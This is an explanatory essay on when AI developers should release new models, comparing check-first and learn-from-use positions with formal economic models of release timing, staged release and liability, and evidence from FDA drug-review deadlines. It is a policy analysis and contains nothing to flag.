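# Delaying AI Releases Until They Are Ready, and What Staged Release Does for Safety

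## What a release decision involves, and the two positions on timing

Companies that build large AI models release new versions every few months. A version is a named or numbered model offered as a product, together with its safeguards. Release, which many developers call deployment or external deployment, means making the model available to people outside the company that built it. The company can hold each version until it meets a safety standard, or release it and fix the remaining faults in later versions.

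People who work on AI safety disagree about which policy leads to safer models. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how many faults testing can find, how developers behave when outsiders are watching or a deadline is near, and whether developers fix the faults users find.

### From the end of training to release

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. They then train a promising checkpoint further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. By the time serious safety testing starts, they may have several candidates for the next version.

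Some of the tests measure capability, such as whether the model knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. Others measure how hard it is to get round the safeguards, such as classifiers, which are separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Some developers also give an external evaluator early access to test the model. When a test finds a problem, the developer changes the model or its safeguards and then has to repeat at least some of the tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that risk-management standards call for this reassessment. It also treats the final decision as covering how the developer will make the model available and on what conditions, as well as whether to release it. Developers usually publish a system card with the release, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

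The release bar is the standard a version must meet before release, and a version that meets it is release-worthy. A version is held back if the developer finishes it but does not release it, either for a time or for good. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a release bar. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model could help cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates a model's capability "High" if the model could amplify existing routes to such harm, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. It rates the capability "Critical" if the model could open up new routes, and then requires these safeguards during development too.

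What counts as sufficient is a judgement, so it matters who makes it. Under the April 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Under Amazon's rules, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), senior leaders review the test results for the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". In both companies, the people who decide also run the business that gains from the release. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that people with an interest in deploying a technology should not be the only judges of its safety, a principle already applied to makers of food and medicines.

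People also use a model before it is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research on closed-off computers, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Testing a model only when it is about to be released does not catch misbehavior during training or inside the company, which is the subject of METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A delay can also widen the gap between internal and public models, which is the worry in AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*.

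### Models that a developer can take back, and models it cannot

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For timing, the most important distinction is whether the model stays on the company's computers or people can download it.

When the company runs the model itself, users reach it through a website or an API, which lets other software use the model. The company can see how people use the model, limit the number of requests, cut off an account or tighten a filter. It can also withdraw the released version and restore the earlier one, which is called a rollback. These measures don't undo harm already done, but they stop the fault from causing more.

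An open-weight model is one whose parameters can be downloaded and run on other machines by anyone with access. Such models are better for research, as Solaiman notes, but their misuse is hard to track and users can more easily weaken or disable the safety controls. Restricting who may download the model helps only in part, because anyone who has the file can share it. The developer can publish a safer version later, but the old one stays in circulation and nobody has to switch. The developer therefore has to have nearly all the protection it can provide in place by the day of release.

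A developer can also release a model in stages, leaving time between them to watch for misuse and study possible harms. The term "staged release" covers both releasing successively larger versions of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, and opening access to successively wider groups of users. A stage in which only chosen organisations or vetted users have access is called a limited release.

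### The check-first position

On the check-first view, developers make a model safe mainly by what they do before release, and the release itself gives them the reason to do it. This view combines two claims. The scrutiny claim is that developers check more when they know that customers, journalists and external evaluators will examine the result. The deadline claim is that a fixed date makes developers finish checks they would otherwise put off. The claims need separate evidence, because a company can face scrutiny without a fixed date, or set itself a date that no outsider knows about.

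Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has described how pressure of this sort can work inside a firm. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. When announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped for an "internal forcing function", in which staff would treat important safeguards as requirements for launching a model and so make faster progress on them. Anthropic says this happened with its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. But the pressure came from a condition on release, not a calendar date, so the example supports having a release bar more than it supports the deadline claim.

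Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, has argued against tying safety requirements to model releases, because companies are in a rush to ship and any work that blocks a launch is likely to be rushed and done poorly. Greenblatt would rather have companies disclose safety information on a regular schedule, perhaps quarterly. Anthropic's 2026 policy moves partway toward this, with risk reports every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy has no gate before release, but also accepted that a report that cannot block anything is more likely to be honest and complete. This is a difficulty for the check-first position, because the more a check can delay a launch, the more the company gains by passing it with as little effort as possible.

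### The learn-from-use position

The opposing view is that releasing a model makes later versions safer, because use reveals faults that tests miss. This view supports iterative deployment, in which a developer releases successive versions and applies what it learns from each to the next. OpenAI is its best-known advocate. In a comment to the US government on open model weights, OpenAI repeated its 2023 statement that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because a company cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology, however much it tests.

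OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fuller statement, which rests on a view about how AI will develop. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little about dangerous models from today's, and it would be sensible to practise by treating current models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI explained its early caution over GPT-2 this way. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each similar to the one before, so lessons carry over and release "aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual progress also gives society time to adapt.

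OpenAI cautioned, however, that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable even given its benefits, the company said it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed, not the AI itself.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already taken the idea further in April 2023, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Brockman wanted the technology to have "early and frequent contact with reality", and suggested that a developer could release successive checkpoints of a single training run instead of infrequent major upgrades. Each model would then differ only a little from one whose faults people already knew. The drawback, which Brockman doesn't mention in the quoted remark, is that the developer would have to make more release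 decisions, with less time to test before each.

The assumption of gradual progress has drawn the most criticism. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz agreed with iterative deployment for present models, given proper precautions, but expected jumps in which the old safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous. In his view, the policy is good only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. He added that a developer can be bolder with a model it can still switch off.

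Fortune (2025) reported a different objection from Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. He thought the statement inclined the company to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The burden of proof matters because tests often give unclear answers. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them did not show that the risk was high either, and the slower studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. When the evidence is this unclear, a company that needs proof of danger to delay a model will release it, even though it would have waited under a rule requiring proof of safety.

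A developer can hold parts of both positions. OpenAI, for example, has a release bar and a policy of iterative deployment. The positions conflict when a version has not clearly met the bar and the developer must choose between another month of testing and a month of use.

### Three kinds of deadline

The deadline claim is more complicated than it sounds, because different deadlines put pressure on different people. If the work is unfinished on the day, the product may ship anyway, or the developer may face a penalty for being late.

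A launch date is the day on which a developer plans to ship, and the developer can move it. If the checks are incomplete by then, the company can ship anyway and leave users with the risk, or it can postpone and lose sales, and perhaps ground to its rivals. The prospect of those losses is a good reason to start testing early and put enough people on it if the release bar is firm, but a reason to cut testing short if the bar is soft. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gives meeting the bar priority over the date in remarks in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). For Toner, the point of pacing AI development is that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, which is different from a fixed delay.

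Medicines regulators work to decision deadlines, the dates by which a reviewer must approve or refuse a product. The developer cannot release the product without approval, and it risks a refusal if its work is unfinished and its evidence is thin. But the reviewer may not have finished by the deadline, and must then approve despite doubts or refuse and face complaints. Studies of these deadlines mostly show how time pressure affects reviewers, and provide less evidence about how it affects developers.

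The disclosure deadline comes from software security. Someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the company and sets a date on which the flaw will become public, fixed or not. The product is usually already in use, so there is no launch to postpone. If the repair is late, the company is embarrassed and its customers face a greater risk of attack. The company also cannot move the date by itself, which makes this the hardest of the deadlines to evade. The deadline concerns repair after release, which matters to the learn-from-use position because the faults users find make later versions safer only if somebody fixes them.

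### What each position predicts

Each claim has consequences that evidence can support or contradict.

| Claim | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny makes developers check more | More tests and more repairs before release when outsiders will examine the results; fewer checks on models that only staff use | The same checks with or without an audience, or longer reports with no better safeguards |
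| A fixed date makes developers finish the checks | Teams with a date complete more of their planned checks, and products finished close to the date are no worse than others | More faults, found later, in products that were shipped or approved just before a deadline |
| Use finds faults that tests miss, so later versions are safer | Serious faults that competent testing had not found, then repairs, then fewer faults of the same kind in the next version | Faults that a few more weeks of testing would have caught, faults that return, or grave harm before the repair arrives |

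A fault found after launch can support either position. It supports checking first if a test for it existed and the developer skipped it or ran out of time, but it supports learning from use if no practical test would have found it, since waiting would have gained nothing. It is often unclear from case reports which of these happened. Raw counts of faults can also mislead, because a newer version may have more users and more abilities than the last, and people will then report more problems even if the model has become safer at any given task. The check-first position also gives no reason to expect a version to become safer if it is held back for three months and nobody tests it.

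## What formal models say about when to release

Since the late 1970s, software engineers and economists have used equations to model the release decision. These equations show how the best release date changes when a single assumption changes, and therefore which facts the two sides need to argue about, but they cannot show how many faults an AI model has or how its developer will behave. Most of this work concerns ordinary software or risky products in general, and the numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

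### One developer with no rival

The simplest case is a company that has no competitor and wants to keep its total costs down. It tests its product, repairs the faults it finds, and must choose a day to stop testing. A lot of later work builds on a model of testing by Goel and Okumoto (1979), which *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time* classifies as a non-homogeneous Poisson process. This means that faults turn up at random, at an average rate that changes over time. In this model the rate falls because each remaining fault has the same chance of turning up on any given day, and fewer remain as testing continues.

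Suppose the product starts with *a* faults and testers find a share *b* of the remaining ones each day. By day T they can expect to have found a(1 − e^(−bT)) faults, which leaves ae^(−bT).

Kumar et al., in *Optimal Decisions on Software Release*, credit Okumoto and Goel with the basic rule for choosing the cheapest day. Let c₁ be the cost of repairing a fault before release, c₂ the cost of repairing it afterwards, and c₃ the cost of a day's testing. If users eventually run into every fault that is left, releasing on day T costs the company

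C(T) = c₁a(1 − e^(−bT)) + c₂ae^(−bT) + c₃T

One more day of testing costs c₃. It catches about abe^(−bT) faults, and each of them saves the company c₂ − c₁. The company should keep testing while the day's saving is greater than the day's cost, and stop when ab(c₂ − c₁)e^(−bT) = c₃. Solving for T gives the best release day:

T = (1/b) × ln( ab(c₂ − c₁) / c₃ )

Suppose a product has 100 faults, and each day testers find 5% of those that remain. Repairing a fault early costs 1 unit, and each day of testing costs 5.

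| Cost of repairing a fault after release | Best release day | Faults left on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 11 |
| 100 | 92 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 138 | 0.1 on average |

If late repair costs ten times as much, the best release date is only 46 to 48 days later. The delay grows with the logarithm of the cost because testing removes a constant share of the remaining faults each day. The company then wants about a tenth as many faults left at release, and cutting the number to a tenth takes 46 days whether it starts at 100 faults or 10.

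Underestimating the cost of late repair is more expensive than overestimating it. If the true cost is 100 and the company assumes it is 10, it releases on day 44 and pays about 1,420 in total, compared with 660 if it had released on the best day. If the true cost is 10 and the company assumes it is 100, it pays about 570 instead of 420.

A company gains less by waiting for tests when the tests are worse, which is the core of the learn-from-use argument. Suppose testers find only 0.5% of the remaining faults each day. Even the first day of testing then catches just half a fault, which saves 4.5 if late repair costs 10. The day itself costs 5, so the company should release at once. Similarly, if half of the 100 faults can never show up in testing, the best release day moves from day 44 to day 30.

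But the formula assumes that the company will eventually release the product. The 50 hidden faults cost 10 each whenever the product is released, and if they are serious enough, the company would do better not to release it at all. To decide whether to release, the company has to compare the cost of the faults with the value of the product, which the formula leaves out.

Irreparable harm is a further problem, because a repair cost assumes that fixing the fault also ends the harm. If a fault could lead to deaths, c₂ has to include them, and minimising the average cost is then a poor guide because a single bad outcome may be unacceptable. A developer could instead limit the chance that any such fault remains. In Goel and Okumoto's process that chance is 1 − exp(−ae^(−bT)). With the same 100 faults and 5% a day, it takes 184 days to bring the chance down to 1% and 230 days to bring it down to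 0.1%.

Because the waiting time grows logarithmically, a tenfold gain in safety takes only another 46 days. But the calculation covers only faults that testing can find. If the tests cannot find a catastrophic fault, waiting does not reduce the danger from it. The developer also has to estimate *a* and *b* from the faults found so far, which contain little information about kinds of fault that nobody has looked for.

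### When the company can patch its product

A software company can write a patch once and send it to all its customers at almost no extra cost, while a car maker has to repair every faulty car it sold. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) builds a model on this difference. A larger market brings in more money from an early sale but leaves the cost of the patch unchanged, so the company has more reason to ship early with more faults and patch them later. For physical goods, the paper found that market size does not affect the choice of quality.

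In the 2003 working paper, the same researchers showed that early entry and spending on patches reinforce each other. A firm that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market sooner. When they added a competitor to the model, the firm whose product customers value more entered earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more faults at first, but customers get it sooner and receive better support afterwards.

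In the 2006 model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society. This is probably because customers gain from having the product sooner, but the seller cannot collect all of that gain in the price. The result is most plausible where the faults mainly hurt paying customers, who can refuse to buy. Harm to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack that an AI model helped to plan, would make the best release date for society later.

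The cost structure carries over to an AI model that the developer runs on its own computers, but much less well to an open-weight model. Even when the developer runs the model, only the repair is a fixed cost. The harm done before the repair grows with the number of users, so in a large market patching costs little per user, but a slow patch does more damage.

Users can also help find faults. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, modelled a company that learns of faults from its customers' error reports. As an example, they quote a 2002 memo in which Microsoft told customers that error reports had helped it eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP. In the model, early release lowers the company's cost of finding faults and gives it longer to sell the product before it goes out of date. In some cases, however,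 the company does better to release later as reporting improves, perhaps because users who report quickly need less time to find the same faults.

### A race between two developers

A company with a rival also has to consider what it loses by releasing second. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) treats this as a preemption game, in which each company would like to wait but fears that the other will release first. Qi describes the preprint as preliminary and incomplete, and two of its main results do not follow from its equations. The basic game is still useful because it separates the effect of the race from the effect of ignoring harm to others.

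Each of two developers releases one AI system, once. The quality of the system rises with development time *t*, quickly at first and then more slowly, as q = 1 − e^(−t). The first developer to release gets a larger share of the market. In the example here the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Later profits count for less, at a discount rate of 0.1, so a developer that releases at time *t* earns

e^(−0.1t) × q × (its market share)

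Time in the model has no calendar unit, so release dates can only be compared with one another. The harm to society from a release is (1 − q)², and it falls as quality q rises.

A lone firm would release at time 2.40, when quality is 0.91 and further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. The discounted value of the whole market is then 0.715.

If a rival has already released, the second firm no longer has a reason to hurry, so it too does best to wait until 2.40, and it earns 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286. A firm that releases first very early earns less than this because its product is poor, so neither firm wants to go first then. The two payoffs become equal at about 0.72, when quality is only 0.51. After that date, the first firm to release earns more than the second, so each would try to release just before the other. The first release therefore comes at about 0.72.

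Qi's socially optimal release date, which accounts for the harm, is 2.64. Most of the gap in this example comes from the race, because the lone firm releases only slightly too early even though it ignores harm. If society gives the harm ten times the weight, however, the optimal date moves to about 3.29 and the lone firm's error becomes much larger.

Raising the first-mover share from 0.6 to 0.7 makes the first release earlier, at about 0.38 instead of 0.72. Adding a third firm while the share stays at 0.6 has a similar effect, because the two followers must divide the remaining 0.4. The first release then comes at about 0.28, and its quality falls from 0.51 to about 0.24. Qi concludes that a market with fewer AI developers would have safer releases, which conflicts with the usual aims of competition policy.

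Qi also claims that both firms release together at 0.72, and treats a cluster of four large AI releases in November 2025 as striking confirmation. But under the game's payoffs, the second firm should wait. Two firms that release together at 0.72 each get half the market, worth about 0.24, while a firm that lets its rival go first and waits until 2.40 gets about 0.29. The game therefore predicts one poor early release followed, after a long gap, by a much better one, and the cluster needs some other explanation. One possible explanation is that latecomers lose more of the market with each week, which would give the second firm a reason to follow quickly. Qi assumes, for simplicity, that the second firm keeps its 40% however late it arrives.

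The game also shows why developers might welcome a rule. If both waited until 2.40 and split the market, each would earn about 0.36, more than either gets from the race. But neither can rely on the other's promise to wait unless breaking it carries a penalty. Qi cites Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause as an example of competition undermining a promise.

A minimum quality standard, in effect a release bar that the developer cannot lower, solves the problem in the game. If a regulator forbids release below a quality of 0.93, both firms release at 2.64. A charge equal to the harm done helps less, moving the first release from 0.72 to about 1.05, because firms still gain by going first.

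### A compulsory waiting period

Qi claims that making developers wait between declaring a version finished and releasing it can reduce safety, even though the rule is meant to improve it. Suppose the wait is 0.5 and developers may not change the version during that time. According to Qi, the race still leads them to release at 0.72, so they stop work at 0.22 and quality at release falls from 0.51 to 0.20.

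This conclusion doesn't follow either. The wait delays both firms' income by the same amount, so it multiplies both payoffs by e^(−0.05). Going first and going second therefore still have equal payoffs when work stops at 0.72. The developers finish at 0.72 as before and release the same product, with a quality of 0.51, at 1.22. Qi derives the equal-payoff condition correctly in the appendix but then subtracts the waiting time from the answer without a reason.

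Quality does fall to 0.20 if something else fixes the launch date at 0.72, such as a promise to investors. The effect of a compulsory wait therefore depends on whether the launch date can move and whether work can continue:

| Conditions | Work stops | Release | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory wait | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| No changes during the wait; launch date free to move | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
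| No changes during the wait; launch date fixed | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Work continues; the wait can start at any time | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Work continues; the wait cannot start before 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.70 |

Only the last arrangement gives users a better product. In the fourth, developers start the clock early, at 0.22, and carry on as they would have anyway. In the second, the public gets the same product later, which postpones both the harm and the benefits but makes nothing safer. A real review could do better, because reviewers can find faults and send the version back for repair. Qi accepts that a wait may help if it screens out bad versions or if work continues during it.

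The case with a fixed launch date matters for the deadline claim. In the game, when compulsory steps must follow development, the developer makes time for them by spending less time on development.

In Qi's game, safety and quality are also the same thing, so every extra week of work reduces harm. But AI developers may use much of a delay to make their model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage. If they don't also improve its safeguards, the delay could make the release more dangerous.

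No one in the basic game learns from use either, because each developer releases a single version and never improves it. In an extension, Qi lets a developer start with a small part of the market. Harm and information both grow with the size of the release, and the best plan is to start small, especially when the harm is very uncertain. But a small release means fewer sales, so the limited stage is shorter when the reward for being first is large. Qi only sketches the proof for this part.

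### Learning from a small group of users

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use a two-period model that focuses on learning about a system's harms. In the first period, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or to a limited group of users. The group's experience may reveal how harmful the system is, and in the second period the developer can expand the release or withdraw the system.

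If society already expects more benefit than harm, the best policy is to release to everyone immediately. A limited release is worthwhile when the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit but the system might still turn out to be good.

The chance of learning something rises with the number of users, but each additional user contributes less than the one before. With μ users the chance is (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number that makes learning certain and α is less than 1. The best size for the group is

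μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

Here N is the whole population, and Λ is the gain per person that society can expect later from having the information, divided by the net harm it expects now from letting one more person use the system.

Suppose the population is 1 million, 10,000 users would be certain to reveal the risk, and α is one half. If Λ is 0.01, the best group size is 2,500 users, which gives a 50% chance of revealing the risk. If the expected net harm per user doubles and the later gain stays the same, Λ falls to 0.005. The best group size falls to 625 users, which gives a 25% chance of revealing the risk.

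In this model, the best trial size falls as the risk grows but never shrinks to zero, because the model assumes that the first few users are extremely informative, that the trial has no fixed cost, and that harm rises in proportion to the number of users. These assumptions fit a chatbot that sometimes gives bad medical advice fairly well, but not a model that could help one person make a biological weapon, because that person might be among the 625 users in the trial.

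For a trial to be useful, the developer must also be able to reverse the release. If it cannot, the information arrives too late to act on, and in the formal model society should simply approve the system if it expects the benefits to outweigh the harm, and otherwise forbid it. An open-weight release is nearly irreversible, but its developer can still hold a trial by offering the system through an API before publishing the weights.

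Without regulation, a developer in this model includes too many people in the trial and withdraws too few harmful systems, because most of the harm falls on others. One remedy is liability, which makes the developer pay for the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risk, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. A developer that expects a tenth of the harm that society expects also expects to pay a tenth as much, so it still takes too much risk. Liability also fails when the law limits what a developer has to pay, because the developer then has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the limit.

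The recommended policy changed between versions of the work. In the 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that compulsory testing or regulatory approval was not enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. In the 2026 version, a regulator sets the maximum size of the trial, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. This gives the best outcome whatever the developer believes, but the model measures welfare by the regulator's own estimate of the risk. A regulator that was too fearful or too relaxed would therefore score just as well and still make bad decisions.

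### Approval, withdrawal and liability

In practice, evidence arrives gradually, both before and after release. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad, but nobody knows which. Testing it before release costs money. After release, evidence arrives without that expense, but a bad product does harm while it remains on sale.

The best policy depends on how confident society is that the product is good. During testing, the developer should abandon the product if confidence falls low enough, release it if confidence rises high enough, and otherwise keep testing. Once the product is on sale, it should stay there until confidence falls to a withdrawal level. That level is lower than the one required for release because withdrawal is final in this model, while leaving the product on sale continues to produce evidence.

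How much doubt society should tolerate for the sake of learning depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a good product brings a benefit of 1 each day and a bad one does harm of H. If nobody could learn anything more, society should keep the product only when the odds that it is good are better than H to 1. Learning from use lowers the required odds by a constant factor, which depends on how quickly evidence arrives and how heavily society discounts the future. Say that it lowers them to a third:

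- If H is 1, society should keep the product down to a confidence of 25%, where without learning it would have needed 50%.
- If H is 100, it should keep the product only down to 97%, where without learning it would have needed 99%.

So the prospect of learning justifies accepting a lot of doubt when the possible harm is moderate, but much less when the harm is large.

Without regulation, the firm in this model releases its product immediately without testing and never withdraws it, because a bad product earns as much as a good one. This assumes that customers cannot recognise a bad product, which is more realistic for hidden or technical dangers than for a chatbot whose mistakes everyone can see.

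Henry and colleagues show that if the firm collects the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for the full harm of a bad one is enough to produce the best decisions. But when a promising product also benefits people who don't pay for it, as a vaccine does, full liability makes the firm give up on it too soon. If these wider benefits are large, it is best to drop liability and rely on a regulator with fairly lenient standards for approval and withdrawal. If they are small, the best policy combines liability with approval and withdrawal.

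The threat of an ordered withdrawal and the threat of liability can lead a firm to take a product off sale at the same point, but they affect testing differently. Under liability, the firm pays for as long as a bad product is on sale, which makes the project less attractive, so the firm abandons testing sooner. Liability also cannot prompt a withdrawal when the damage comes in a single event with a single payment. Once the event is over, the firm has no further reason to withdraw the product, so the regulator has to order it.

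These findings all assume that the firm's test results are public. But AI developers decide much of what goes into a system card, so a regulator or customer may have weaker evidence than the developer does.

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) finds a problem with leaving the search for harm to regulators after release. In its model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. If the firm puts 20% of its resources into the investigation, it has a 20% chance of discovering how harmful the product is, but is less likely to develop it successfully. The regulator can investigate, fine the firm, or ban the product, but only once the product is on the market.

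The researchers first work out the rules that lead the regulator to make the best decisions after release. Under those rules, the firm stops looking for harm. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so investigating can only expose the firm to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown. An investigation might save the product from the ban, but the fine would then take all the profit. To get firms to check beforehand, the rules have to depart from what would be best afterwards, for example by limiting the fines for a very dangerous product.

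This is a reason not to assume that the effects of early checks and learning from use simply add up. The result is limited, though, because Figueroa and colleagues consider products such as asbestos and lead paint, which a firm cannot easily change once somebody discovers the harm. A developer that can retrain its model or add a filter has more to gain from finding a fault early.

Their account of competition is also less pessimistic than Qi's. Each competing firm checks less than a monopolist would, but more firms are checking. If two firms each have a 12% chance of discovering the harm, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, compared with 20% for a monopolist. Competition can increase total checking in this way when luck largely decides which firm wins the market, because a firm then loses little by spending some of its resources on safety. If the firm that invests most in its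 product is fairly sure to win, competition reduces checking.

### Whether waiting brings the information

The models differ on timing mainly because they assume different sources of information. Guerreiro and colleagues point to two 2024 papers that illustrate this. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the risk of a disaster as time passes, whether or not it uses the technology much, so it has a reason to delay. In Gans's model, society learns by using the technology, which can justify spreading it faster if society can reverse the decision.

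Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become known only once they are under way, when undoing them is often possible but costly. Their main example is company mergers. They work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to reopen its decision.

The choice between waiting and releasing therefore depends first on whether testing can find the serious faults. If it can, the Goel-Okumoto rule applies, and the developer should keep testing as long as the faults found in a day are worth more to find than the day's testing costs. If only use will reveal the faults, more testing achieves little, and a limited release makes sense if the developer can withdraw the version before a fault does serious damage. If it cannot withdraw the version in time, neither a longer wait nor a small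 trial solves the problem, and the developer has to decide from the evidence it already has whether to release the version at all.

A single version can have both kinds of fault. A developer might reasonably let users discover that a model gives clumsy answers or refuses harmless requests, but still delay its release until tests show whether it could help someone make a weapon.

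## What deadlines did to safety in medicines and software

Researchers can use formal models to work out how a developer should respond to a deadline, but not how people actually respond. Nobody has run an experiment comparing AI developers who have a fixed date with those who don't. The closest evidence comes from other industries. The US government imposed deadlines on its drug reviewers in 1992 and changed them in 1997, and security researchers set dates for publishing the flaws they find in software.

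### The American drug-review deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. A company applies after years of trials in patients, and the FDA reviews the results. Before 1992 these reviews had no time limit, and critics complained that good drugs reached patients too late. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made drug companies pay fees, which let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications by a set date.

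The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which treat a disease with no satisfactory treatment or improve significantly on existing drugs. For other new drugs it was twelve months, until a 1997 law shortened it to ten. The FDA's goal was to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten. No law forced it to do so, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out, but failure could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

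*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to find out whether the deadlines changed what reviewers did. It estimates the chance, in each month of the review, that a drug still waiting would be approved. For priority drugs under the new deadline, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

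The other drugs provide better evidence that the deadline caused the bunching, because their deadline changed. Approvals peaked in month twelve when the deadline was twelve months. After it became ten months, the chance of approval in month ten rose about nineteenfold, and the peak moved to that month. Anything about the drugs themselves seems unlikely to explain why the peak moved with the deadline.

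### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label.

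FDA officials disputed the result, and the FDA published its own data on 314 new drugs that it had received from 1993 to 2004. These include the safety problems that emerged by the end of 2007:

| Time of approval | Drugs | Withdrawals for safety | New boxed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two months before the deadline | 88 | 5 (5.7%) | 10 (11.4%) |
| Any other time | 226 | 6 (2.7%) | 19 (8.4%) |

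In these figures, the last-minute drugs have about 2.2 times the odds of withdrawal and 1.4 times the odds of a new warning. Both differences are in the same direction as in the 2008 study, but neither is statistically significant. If the deadline made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 19% of the time for withdrawals and 40% of the time for warnings.

With only eleven withdrawals, a single drug can noticeably change the withdrawal rates. The painkiller Vioxx counts as a last-minute approval because its review took 5.9 months. If the FDA had approved it a few weeks later, after the deadline, the rates would have been 4.6% and 3.1%. The ten boxed warnings include the antibiotic Trovan twice, because the FDA lists its two active ingredients separately.

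The FDA's list also contains some evidence about delay. Of the 19 drugs in the second row that later needed a boxed warning, 16 had gone through two or three rounds of review, so the FDA had sent them back at least once. Ketek, another antibiotic, spent four years in review before its approval in 2004 and still needed a boxed warning in 2007. The list doesn't show how many drugs went through several rounds and caused no trouble afterwards, so the extra rounds may well have lowered the risk, though they did not remove it.

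In their 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues used a larger sample of 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. They found that last-minute drugs had 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal, 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. Their manufacturers were also more likely to discontinue a dosage form, but that difference was not significant.

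The withdrawal figure is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a range of about 1.5 to 32 times the odds, partly because the model spreads a handful of withdrawals over 137 diseases. The study is therefore better evidence of a higher risk than of the size of the difference.

The researchers also matched last-minute drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and compared them with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before 1992. Both checks supported the main result. The second is especially useful because it compares the same months of review with and without a deadline, although the FDA's staffing and the detection of side effects had changed between the two periods.

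### Later studies that disagree

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) tracked all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of almost twelve years. Nearly a third had at least one later safety problem, defined as a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Medicines approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many of these events as the others (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1).

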